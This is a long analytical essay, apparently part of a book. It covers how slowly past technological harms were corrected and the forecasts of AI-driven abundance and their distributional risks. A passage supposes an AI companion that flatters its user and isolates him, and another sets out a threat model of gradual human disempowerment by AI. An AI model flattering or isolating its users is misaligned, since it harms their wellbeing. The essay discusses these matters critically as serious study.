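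Meanwhile, babies were being born with arms or legs that were very short or missing, a condition so rare that most doctors never expected to see a case. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers what they had taken, and warned Grünenthal about the drug in mid-November 1961. The Australian obstetrician William McBride had independently come to suspect it. Grünenthal withdrew the drug less than two weeks after Lenz's warning, once a newspaper had reported his suspicions. Thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. The 17 known cases in the United States occurred because Richardson-Merrell had already given doctors millions of tablets for supposed trials.

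About 5,000 of the affected babies were born in West Germany, or roughly 1,250 for each year the drug was on sale. The United States had more than four times as many births. If Kelsey had let the drug through in late 1960 and Americans had taken it as often as Germans did, it might have harmed another 5,000 babies before Lenz spoke out. (The real number would probably have been lower, since sales take time to build up.)

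Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide deformed babies. She held it back because the company hadn't shown that it was safe, so she didn't need to work out what the danger was.

### A century of asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos commercially in the late 1870s and used its fibres to insulate boilers, pipes and ships. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope, according to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction*. In 1906 a French inspector described deaths at an asbestos textile factory. Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives the number in his report as 16 in the first five years, while a timeline in *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight* gives 50.

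Nobody followed up these reports with a systematic study of workers' health at the time, although the European Environment Agency judges in *Twelve late lessons* that the methods then available were good enough for one. In 1930 a government medical inspector, Edward Merewether, finally published one. He had examined 363 asbestos textile workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter. Thomas Legge, a former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed", a remark Gee and Greenberg quote at the start of their history, *Asbestos*.

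Regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only the dustiest factory work, not the men who fitted insulation in ships and buildings. *The British approach to asbestos standard setting* (Greenberg, 2004) reports that Britain then kept lowering its limits on the dust. The early limits were supposed to prevent lung scarring, and the later ones to reduce both scarring and cancer to an acceptable level.

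The evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had lived near the mines but never worked in them. Yet asbestos imports into what is now the European Union didn't peak until the mid-1970s. A country's mesothelioma cases peak 50 to 60 years after its asbestos imports do, so Europeans are still dying from asbestos that builders installed half a century ago.

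Asbestos manufacturers were partly to blame for the delay. The British Safety Council's *Climate change* says that they paid for research and suppressed adverse findings. But asbestos also had real uses, and as late as 1990 Murray's *Asbestos* argued that it was still valuable if industry controlled it properly. Such control might work inside a factory, but it does little to protect an electrician who unknowingly drills into asbestos in an old wall. Britain banned the last common type in 1999, while Russia and China still mine it.

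### How long correction took

Effective control in this table means an end to nearly all new sales in the place named.

| Technology | First credible warning | Convincing evidence | Effective control | Time from warning to control | Time from evidence to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany | December 1960 | November 1961 | November 1961 | 11 months | Under two weeks |
| CFCs, rich countries | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 | 22 years | 9 years |
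| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1979 | 1986 | 61 years | 7 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 101 years | 69 years |

The dates in the middle columns involve some judgement. Someone could reasonably say that the evidence against asbestos became convincing only in 1960, when doctors linked it to mesothelioma, but that still leaves a gap of 39 years. For leaded petrol, the length of the delay depends heavily on which column you count from. Most of its 61 years passed before anyone had shown that ordinary exposure did harm, and American regulators started to act six years before this was shown. With asbestos, most of the delay came after the evidence was convincing.

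The European Environment Agency found gaps of many years or decades in most of its case studies. But its editors chose cases in which regulators acted too late, so those gaps are probably longer than usual.

### Six conditions

Six conditions help to explain why some harms ended so much sooner than others:

| Condition | Thalidomide | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible early | Yes, at birth | No, after about 55 years | No | No, often 20 to 50 years after exposure |
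| Cause traceable | Yes | Yes, once chemists looked | With great difficulty | Yes |
| Effects reversible | New cases stop within nine months, but injuries are permanent | Over decades | Blood lead falls, but lost IQ doesn't return | No |
| Substitute available | Yes | Within a few years | Yes, at a higher price | Slowly, one use at a time |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few mines, thousands of users |
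| Someone with power to act | Yes in the United States, barely in West Germany | Only by treaty | Not in 1925, yes from 1970 | Yes, but they used it timidly |

Thalidomide met nearly all the conditions that made a harmful technology easier to stop. It caused a rare and obvious injury within months, so one doctor asking questions could find the cause. If it had instead lowered every exposed child's IQ by three points, it might have stayed on sale for decades.

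Animal tests don't reliably reveal hidden harms. Lead, mercury and PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) damage the human nervous system at intakes about 1,000 times lower than rodent studies predict, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* (Wigle and Lanphear, 2005). Rats and mice are also much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are, so the usual tests of the 1950s could easily have missed the danger even if Grünenthal had run them on pregnant animals.

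Having few producers helps regulators who already have independent evidence of harm, but it can also keep them from getting that evidence. DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs mattered so much because it was the largest maker. The handful of companies that made lead additives could control most of the research on them.

An authority with the power to stop a harmful technology seems closest to being essential. Joel Mokyr argues in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* that whoever causes a harm has no incentive to pay for a remedy when the harm falls on everybody else, so regulators or courts have to compel them. No such authority can make states give up nuclear weapons, even though the harm is obvious, its cause is certain and only nine states have them.

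Mokyr also thinks that local harms such as lead and asbestos are easier to deal with than planetary ones such as CFCs, because one country can act alone. That is plausible, but rich countries got rid of CFCs much faster than lead or asbestos, apparently because cheap substitutes and a small industry mattered more than the need for a treaty. His argument fits climate change better, since substitutes cost more and nearly everyone produces emissions.

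Four cases are too few to show how much weight each of the six conditions deserves. Cigarettes, which are not in the table, show that a harm can meet several of the conditions and still last for generations. By the 1950s researchers had traced lung cancer to smoking, a few large companies made most cigarettes, and governments had the power to restrict them. Smoking still kills millions of people a year. The harm takes decades to appear, addicted smokers don't readily accept a substitute, and governments collect a lot of tobacco tax.

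### The Collingridge dilemma

Two of the conditions tend to change in opposite directions as a technology spreads. Its harms become easier to see, but it becomes harder to replace. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people can see the need, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

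Leaded petrol became harder to withdraw as its use spread. In 1923 only one city was selling it, and refiners could have stopped immediately. By the 1970s many older engines relied on lead to protect their exhaust valves, so filling stations had to keep selling leaded petrol alongside unleaded.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, rather than rely on better prediction. Suppose carmakers can spend $10 million designing engines that run on either of two fuels. If the first fuel proves harmful, switching to the second will then cost $200 million instead of $1 billion. With a 2% chance of harm, the expected saving is 0.02 × $800 million, or $16 million. The flexible design is therefore worth its $10 million, even though the carmakers will probably never need it.

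People have controlled some technologies, so the dilemma does not hold in its extreme form. Edward Parson, an American scholar of environmental law, explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine may still emit soot, and regulators know what soot does and how to limit it. Most of the successes of the past few decades involved familiar harms like this. The slow and bitter disputes were usually about newly discovered ways of doing harm, as with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. Lead fits this pattern too. Doctors had known for centuries that it was a poison, but they had not known that it harmed children who seemed healthy.

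Kelsey's method also gets around the dilemma, because regulators can act while change is still easy if a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. Congress strengthened this approach in 1962 by requiring companies to show that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval, where before they could sell it if the FDA failed to object. The number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists replied that the number had already been falling, and that it also fell in countries without the new law. Still, delaying a good drug can kill patients, as selling a bad one can, and the deaths from delay are much harder to identify.

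### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

The same objection applies to nuclear power. Its supporters argue that excessive regulation made reactors too expensive, so power companies burned more coal, and the resulting air pollution killed far more people than reactors would have.

The safety figures strongly favour nuclear power. Markandya and Wilkinson estimate that coal causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. Our World in Data gives about 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure comes from European plants in the early 2000s. American plants were cleaner by 2010, and Parson reports that they caused about 13,200 deaths that year. They generated roughly 1,850 terawatt-hours, so the rate was about 7 deaths per terawatt-hour. The nuclear figure depends on how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill, and Parson uses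 the common estimate of about 4,000. Even with a high estimate of 60,000, spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that all reactors have produced, nuclear power would cause about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour.

Parson imagines the United States replacing its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors. He says the country could suffer up to three Chernobyl disasters a year and still save thousands of lives. That is right for 2004, when coal caused about 23,600 deaths, but by 2010 the switch would have saved only about 1,000 lives. Fear of radiation can also kill. Parson attributes roughly 50 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and Japanese officials have since certified more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture as related to the disaster, mainly among old people who had to leave their homes. Parson projects essentially no deaths from the radiation, though the evacuation helped to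 keep exposure low.

It is far less clear how much regulation raised the cost of reactors. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a prominent supporter of nuclear power, claimed in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after adjusting for inflation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke the costs down item by item. They found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But rules can raise soft costs too, for instance when a design change leaves a crew waiting, so these figures don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

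Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, blame economics for the decline of nuclear power in America. Orders for reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, because borrowing had become expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. They cut back on coal plants as well. This is good evidence that the accident didn't start the decline. It is weaker evidence against regulation as a cause, because regulation was already tightening in the early 1970s and helped make reactors expensive.

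American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. A hundred of them might have generated 700 terawatt-hours a year. If all of that had replaced coal power that caused 7 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would have saved about 4,900 lives a year. If regulation caused only a quarter of the cancellations, excessive caution led to about 1,200 deaths a year. The number would be lower if some of the reactors would have stood idle or replaced gas. Looser rules might have led to more accidents, but it would take an accident as deadly as Chernobyl every three or four years to kill 1,200 people a year.

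### Counting false alarms

Nuclear power is one of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner collected, mostly from books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met this standard. They classified 28 of the others as real risks, 32 as still undecided, 11 as risks that had never led to regulation, seven as risks that critics had defined too narrowly, and six as trade-offs between one risk and another.

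The four included the swine flu vaccination of 1976 and the label that warned Americans in 1977 that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that doesn't seem to occur in people. The vaccination programme began when President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an army base. About 40 million people were vaccinated before reports of a rare paralysing illness stopped the programme, and the epidemic never came.

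Acting on a warning can be the right decision even if the warning turns out to be false. The vaccine caused the illness in at most about one person in 100,000, and six of the first 107 patients died. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 110. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its medical risk as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.7%. Officials could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, as one adviser suggested, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

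Critics chose the 88 cases, and nobody knows how many sound regulations they passed over, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which regulators raise false alarms. The share also depends on how the 32 undecided cases turn out. Of the 32 settled cases, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If half of the undecided risks turn out not to exist, and regulators had acted on all of them, the share rises to 20 out of 64, almost a third.

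Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. That version's reasons for calling a risk real included a company's contamination of its own product. The published list does contain some odd entries. For example, it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

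Their definition also leaves out two harmful kinds of error. One is a rule that is far too strict for a real risk, which is what critics say about the regulation of nuclear power. The other is a scare that does damage without any regulation. Bendectin, a morning sickness drug from the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, is on the list as an "unregulated alarm". Lawsuits over birth defects drove it off the market in 1983, although large studies found no such effect. American women then went without an effective treatment for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

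The study does show that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty. In the mild form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A fuller version quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, calls for acting despite uncertainty, requiring those who propose a risky activity to show that it is safe, looking for alternatives, and involving the public.

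The strictest versions of the precautionary principle would forbid anything that might do serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, including caution. Applied to electricity, the principle would ban nuclear reactors because they might melt down and coal plants because they pollute the air, but it would also forbid closing them, because power cuts could endanger hospital patients.

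A more useful version sets the standard of evidence according to what is at stake. The European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from a "scientifically based suspicion" to proof "beyond reasonable doubt". If a restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm, it is worth imposing once the chance of that harm exceeds 2%. Restricting CFCs in spray cans met a standard like this in 1974, because pumps and other propellants were cheap. The agency also suggests treating persistence as a warning sign. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new to nature and very stable, and so would take many years to clear if anything went wrong. Nobody could have predicted the damage to ozone from this alone, but it was a reason to keep CFCs out of products that hardly needed them.

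Jason Crawford, the progress advocate who criticised Condorcet's optimism, argues that safety is part of progress, not opposed to it, and that people have to work for it as they do for speed or low cost. One of his examples is factories. From about 1910 American states made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, which gave them a reason to buy machine guards and train their workers. This works well when an injury is immediate and it is clear who should pay. With asbestos, workers' claims came decades after they were exposed. Those claims led Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, to file for bankruptcy in 1982.

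In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed changing the order of invention to try to get protection ready before the danger arrives, which he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) divide protective technologies into those that make a risky technology safer, such as a machine guard; those that defend people against it, such as a vaccine; and those that replace it, such as a refrigerator without CFCs.

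In the earlier example, where the antidote comes 20 years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research still leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Speeding up only the antidote can reduce the risk further. If the danger is due in 20 years and the antidote in 40, doubling the pace of work on the antidote alone means both arrive in year 20.

To do this, however, funders have to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones early on, when Collingridge thought it was hardest. They would have had trouble classifying ammonia synthesis in 1909. Measuring instruments are a safer choice because they can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Lovelock's detector helped save the ozone layer, although he hadn't built it for that.

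## What advanced AI is expected to provide, and for whom

Advanced AI could speed up nearly every kind of invention, both protective and dangerous. The promise is that within about ten years of its arrival, AI will do research much faster than people can, turn the results into cures and cheap goods, and so make most people's lives much better. This could fail if research speeds up but production doesn't, if production soars but most people get little of it, or if people have plenty but don't live well.

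### How AI would create abundance

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse work out the mechanism in most detail. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from the fact that the number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. Once AI systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, they expect AI research effort to grow at least fivefold a year, as developers improve the systems and run more copies of them. They estimate the effect with a formula from growth economics:

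growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the exponent −2.4 accounts for discoveries getting harder once people have made the easy ones. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold. Even in the cautious scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of ordinary progress in ten years.

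The formula accounts for the thinking that research requires but not for the time experiments take. A footnote gives a less favourable formula, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers soon add little because they have to wait for results. The same ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this formula makes the case for a century of progress in a decade less clear. They still think such progress is likely, because AI could design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. But the forecast seems to depend more on how long experiments take than on how fast AI improves.

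A century of progress wouldn't bring abundance by itself. Technology has raised average incomes by around 1% a year. At that rate, incomes would multiply by 2.7 over a century, so someone living on $3 a day would have about $8 a day.

The much larger gains would come from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an "industrial explosion", in which robots directed by AI mine materials and build factories that make more robots. Human labour would no longer limit production. In their example, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. Running it costs perhaps $25,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months, and the owner can spend the earnings on more robots.

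That return can't last, because it is calculated from today's wages. If robots became so common that the same work sold for a tenth of the price, each would earn $25,000 a year, only enough to cover its running costs. Buyers would get very cheap goods, but a person doing the same job would earn a tenth as much as before. A shortage of materials could also slow growth, unless engineers learned to use poorer ores or other metals. Raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated resources.

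### What the developers forecast

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

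Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a larger number of very talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. But the CRISPR example relies on hindsight. It shows that one good idea was available early, but not how many equally promising ideas researchers would have pursued without success.

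Amodei predicts that nearly all natural infectious diseases will be prevented or cured, cancer deaths will fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan will reach 150 years. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%, so his forecast requires somewhat more progress than the compressed century he describes.

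The lifespan forecast is much shakier. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that rise came from saving children, which medicine can't repeat. Nobody is known to have lived past 122, so an average of 150 would require slowing ageing itself, which he accepts would take quite different treatments.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts more weight on production in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots, but those robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories that make the next ones. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. An average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 queries costs about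 3 cents.

In both essays, unlike in Andreessen's manifesto, the good outcome depends on managing serious risks. Altman says that developers must first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman still tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman and Amodei also both run companies that sell AI. Amodei admits that an AI company praising AI can sound like a propagandist, and gives this as one reason he usually talks about the risks instead.

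### What AI has achieved so far

Altman predicted that 2026 would bring systems capable of "novel insights", and in mathematics he seems to have been right. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up fields like mathematics most, because they need no laboratory.

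AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. But a predicted structure is still a long way from a treatment, because researchers have to find a molecule that works on the protein and test it in people. It can also be hard to tell how much credit AI deserves for a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

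Developers also measure the share of their own research that AI does, which matters because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

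An outside test had less favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging whether the result is good.

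### Why far more code produced few extra releases

AI's effect on finished products is easiest to measure in software, because developers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common.

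Developers who used every generation of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Somebody still has to review the code, fix it and decide whether to release it, and AI has sped up these steps much less. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is very low. If code and review matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

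output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

If code, review and output all start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises output by only 26%, because the same people have to review it all. Doubling both code and review doubles output.

The figures of 180% and 30% aren't quite comparable. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since these can't release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so the gap is still large. Part of it may close with time, because developers may release code months after writing it and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

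Releasing more software didn't lead people to use more of it either. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Better programming also can't increase the number of hours people have each day to spend on apps.

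This is good evidence that final output doesn't necessarily rise as fast as the first task AI speeds up, but weaker evidence about advanced AI, which could by definition review code as well as write it. The bottleneck would then move to whatever work AI still couldn't speed up. If a drug takes five years in the laboratory and five more in trials, cutting the laboratory work to a month only roughly halves the total. Amodei expects AI to find ways round many such limits over time, for example by making simulations good enough to replace some trials.

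### Who would get the gains

Even if AI made the world much richer, most people might receive little of the money. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and that share has been stable for over a century. Suppose AI multiplies output by ten while labour's share falls to 5%. For every $100 the economy used to produce, of which workers received $60, it would now produce $1,000, of which workers would receive $50. To benefit, people would then need income from company shares or from the state.

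*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger goes well beyond wages. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work. A firm that depends on its staff has to keep them willing to work, and a state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. Even the cruellest governments in history needed people, which limited how badly they could treat everyone and still survive. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore its citizens more safely.

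Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI rebelling. Firms that insist on human decisions lose customers to firms that let faster AI systems decide, and the winners use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might stay comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Either could be permanent, so Kulveit and colleagues count disempowerment as a possible existential catastrophe.

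Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing workers. Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa, yet a survey in 2006 found about three-quarters of its people in poverty, and one family has ruled since independence in 1968. Norway put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The country was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people if they are strong before the money arrives. AI would be a harder test, because even oil states need their citizens as soldiers, nurses and officials.

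Critics of the argument can also point to pensioners, who do little paid work. Rich democracies still spend a great deal on them because they vote and other people care about them. Economic usefulness therefore isn't the only thing that protects people. But votes and sympathy might not be enough alone, since today's workers also support pensions because they expect to need them.

Another reply is that well-aligned AI could help people protect themselves. If everyone had an adviser as capable as the best lawyers and economists, people would be less likely to give up control without noticing. That seems right, but people may also give up control knowingly. A manager may understand that handing decisions to AI weakens people's influence, and still do it because her competitors have. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions isn't enough.

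However, great wealth would make sharing much cheaper. If world output grew a hundredfold, giving away 1% of it would provide as much as the whole world produces today. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that countries would have less reason to fight over shares, since 20% of an economy of 1,000 is 200, while 30% of an economy of 100 is only 30. This is a strong argument for cooperation between countries that could otherwise spoil the gains. It applies less to people with nothing to bargain with. They would depend on the generosity of others, and rich countries have lately given only about 0.3% of their national income in aid.

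When British workers' wages finally caught up in the nineteenth century, they still had some bargaining power because employers needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people should secure their share of AI's gains while others still need their work.

### Whether everyone is owed a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that sharing the benefits of advanced technology is a duty, not merely an act of generosity. Their central claim is that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from it. They mean that people should actually receive something useful, not just have the opportunity to. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, so the duty would fall partly on his own employer.

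In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved some 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

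Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, each with a different weakness:

- *Human rights.* People have rights to necessities such as food and health care, and technology is often the best way to provide them. But this claim ends once everyone's basic needs are met.
- *Beneficence.* Those who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Advanced AI costs a great deal to build, so the argument works only if the cost counts as small beside the benefit.
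- *Luck of birth.* Children born in poor countries are far more likely to die young, and no child chooses where to be born. Some philosophers agree that this is unfair but deny that it creates duties for people who didn't cause it.
- *Shared knowledge.* Inventors build on work that countless others have done, and AI developers train their systems on it. It is less obvious what a fisherman on a remote island has contributed.
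- *Economic injustice.* The rules of world trade often favour rich countries, and companies that profit from them should help to put this right. That depends on disputed claims about how unfair the rules are.

The arguments support one another fairly well. The islander who has contributed nothing to AI still didn't choose his birthplace, and a person whose basic needs are met may still have contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only a right for inventors to keep all the benefit. They allow inventors a larger reward than everyone else, so their claim is compatible with patents and profits.

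But they leave open how much each person is owed. Suppose AI adds $100 trillion a year to the world's income. If its owners shared 1% of this equally among 8 billion people, each would get $125 a year, or 34 cents a day. Sharing 10% would give each person $3.42 a day, which, unlike the smaller share, would be enough to lift everyone above the World Bank's extreme poverty line. Either share would arguably satisfy a claim to benefit.

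Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention several ways of sharing the gains without choosing between them: free or subsidised access, help with building infrastructure in poorer countries, and a "Windfall Trust" that would pay part of AI's profits to everyone alive. Free access is the easiest for a company to offer, but it helps least where people lack electricity or an internet connection.

### A rich world that still falls short

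People with plenty of money and safe AI might still not flourish. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness but less about what makes a life go well. An AI companion could refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its user, waste his time and leave him with fewer friends. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to build systems that support health, purpose and close relationships. This risks letting a company decide how its customers should live, so the researchers would let users and communities choose the goals.

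*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill and several co-authors, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that humanity could survive, grow rich and avoid tyranny, yet still achieve only a small fraction of the value of the best feasible future. One serious moral mistake might be enough to cause this loss. Factory farming may already be such a mistake, and a future society might make a similar one about digital minds, if they can suffer, or about how to use the resources of space.

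Small failings could matter a great deal if, as in one simple model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as how many beings exist, how well their lives go and how fairly they treat one another. A society that scores 60% on each factor would then achieve 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the best possible value. If value is instead the average of the five scores, it would achieve 60%. So anyone who thinks moral goods mostly add together rather than multiply has much less reason to accept the essays' conclusion.

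The percentages also depend on a view about gambles. The essays' scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 100, so a future worth 10 is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would find that absurd if the future worth 10 were a world of long, happy and free lives. They could reasonably reply that such a world must be worth far more than 10, because most of what matters has already gone right. That view is harder to hold if a prosperous minority lives alongside a much larger number of beings who suffer.

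The essays describe two more hopeful possibilities. With more time and better advice, people might come to agree on what is valuable. If they don't, they might trade. If one group cares mainly about preserving nature on Earth and another about building happy societies around distant stars, both could get almost everything they want. But trade does nothing for beings whose welfare none of the traders care about, and it can go badly wrong if some groups get their way by threatening to create things that others hate.

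A more practical objection is that people don't need to get everything right at once, because a surviving society can correct its mistakes, as Britain and the United States did when they eventually abolished slavery. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could make early decisions unusually permanent. Past rulers died, and their successors could change course, but a government could enforce its constitution indefinitely with AI officials that never need replacing and whose goals never change. Whoever first claims the resources of space might also keep them.

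## Testing whether the record applies to AI

If advanced AI makes early decisions permanent, people will have less chance to correct its harms than they had with leaded petrol or CFCs. How worrying this is depends partly on which past technologies AI resembles. It looks promising compared with electricity and vaccines, but alarming compared with nuclear weapons. There is no agreed comparison, so each side can pick one that supports what it already believed.

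### The campaign against nuclear power

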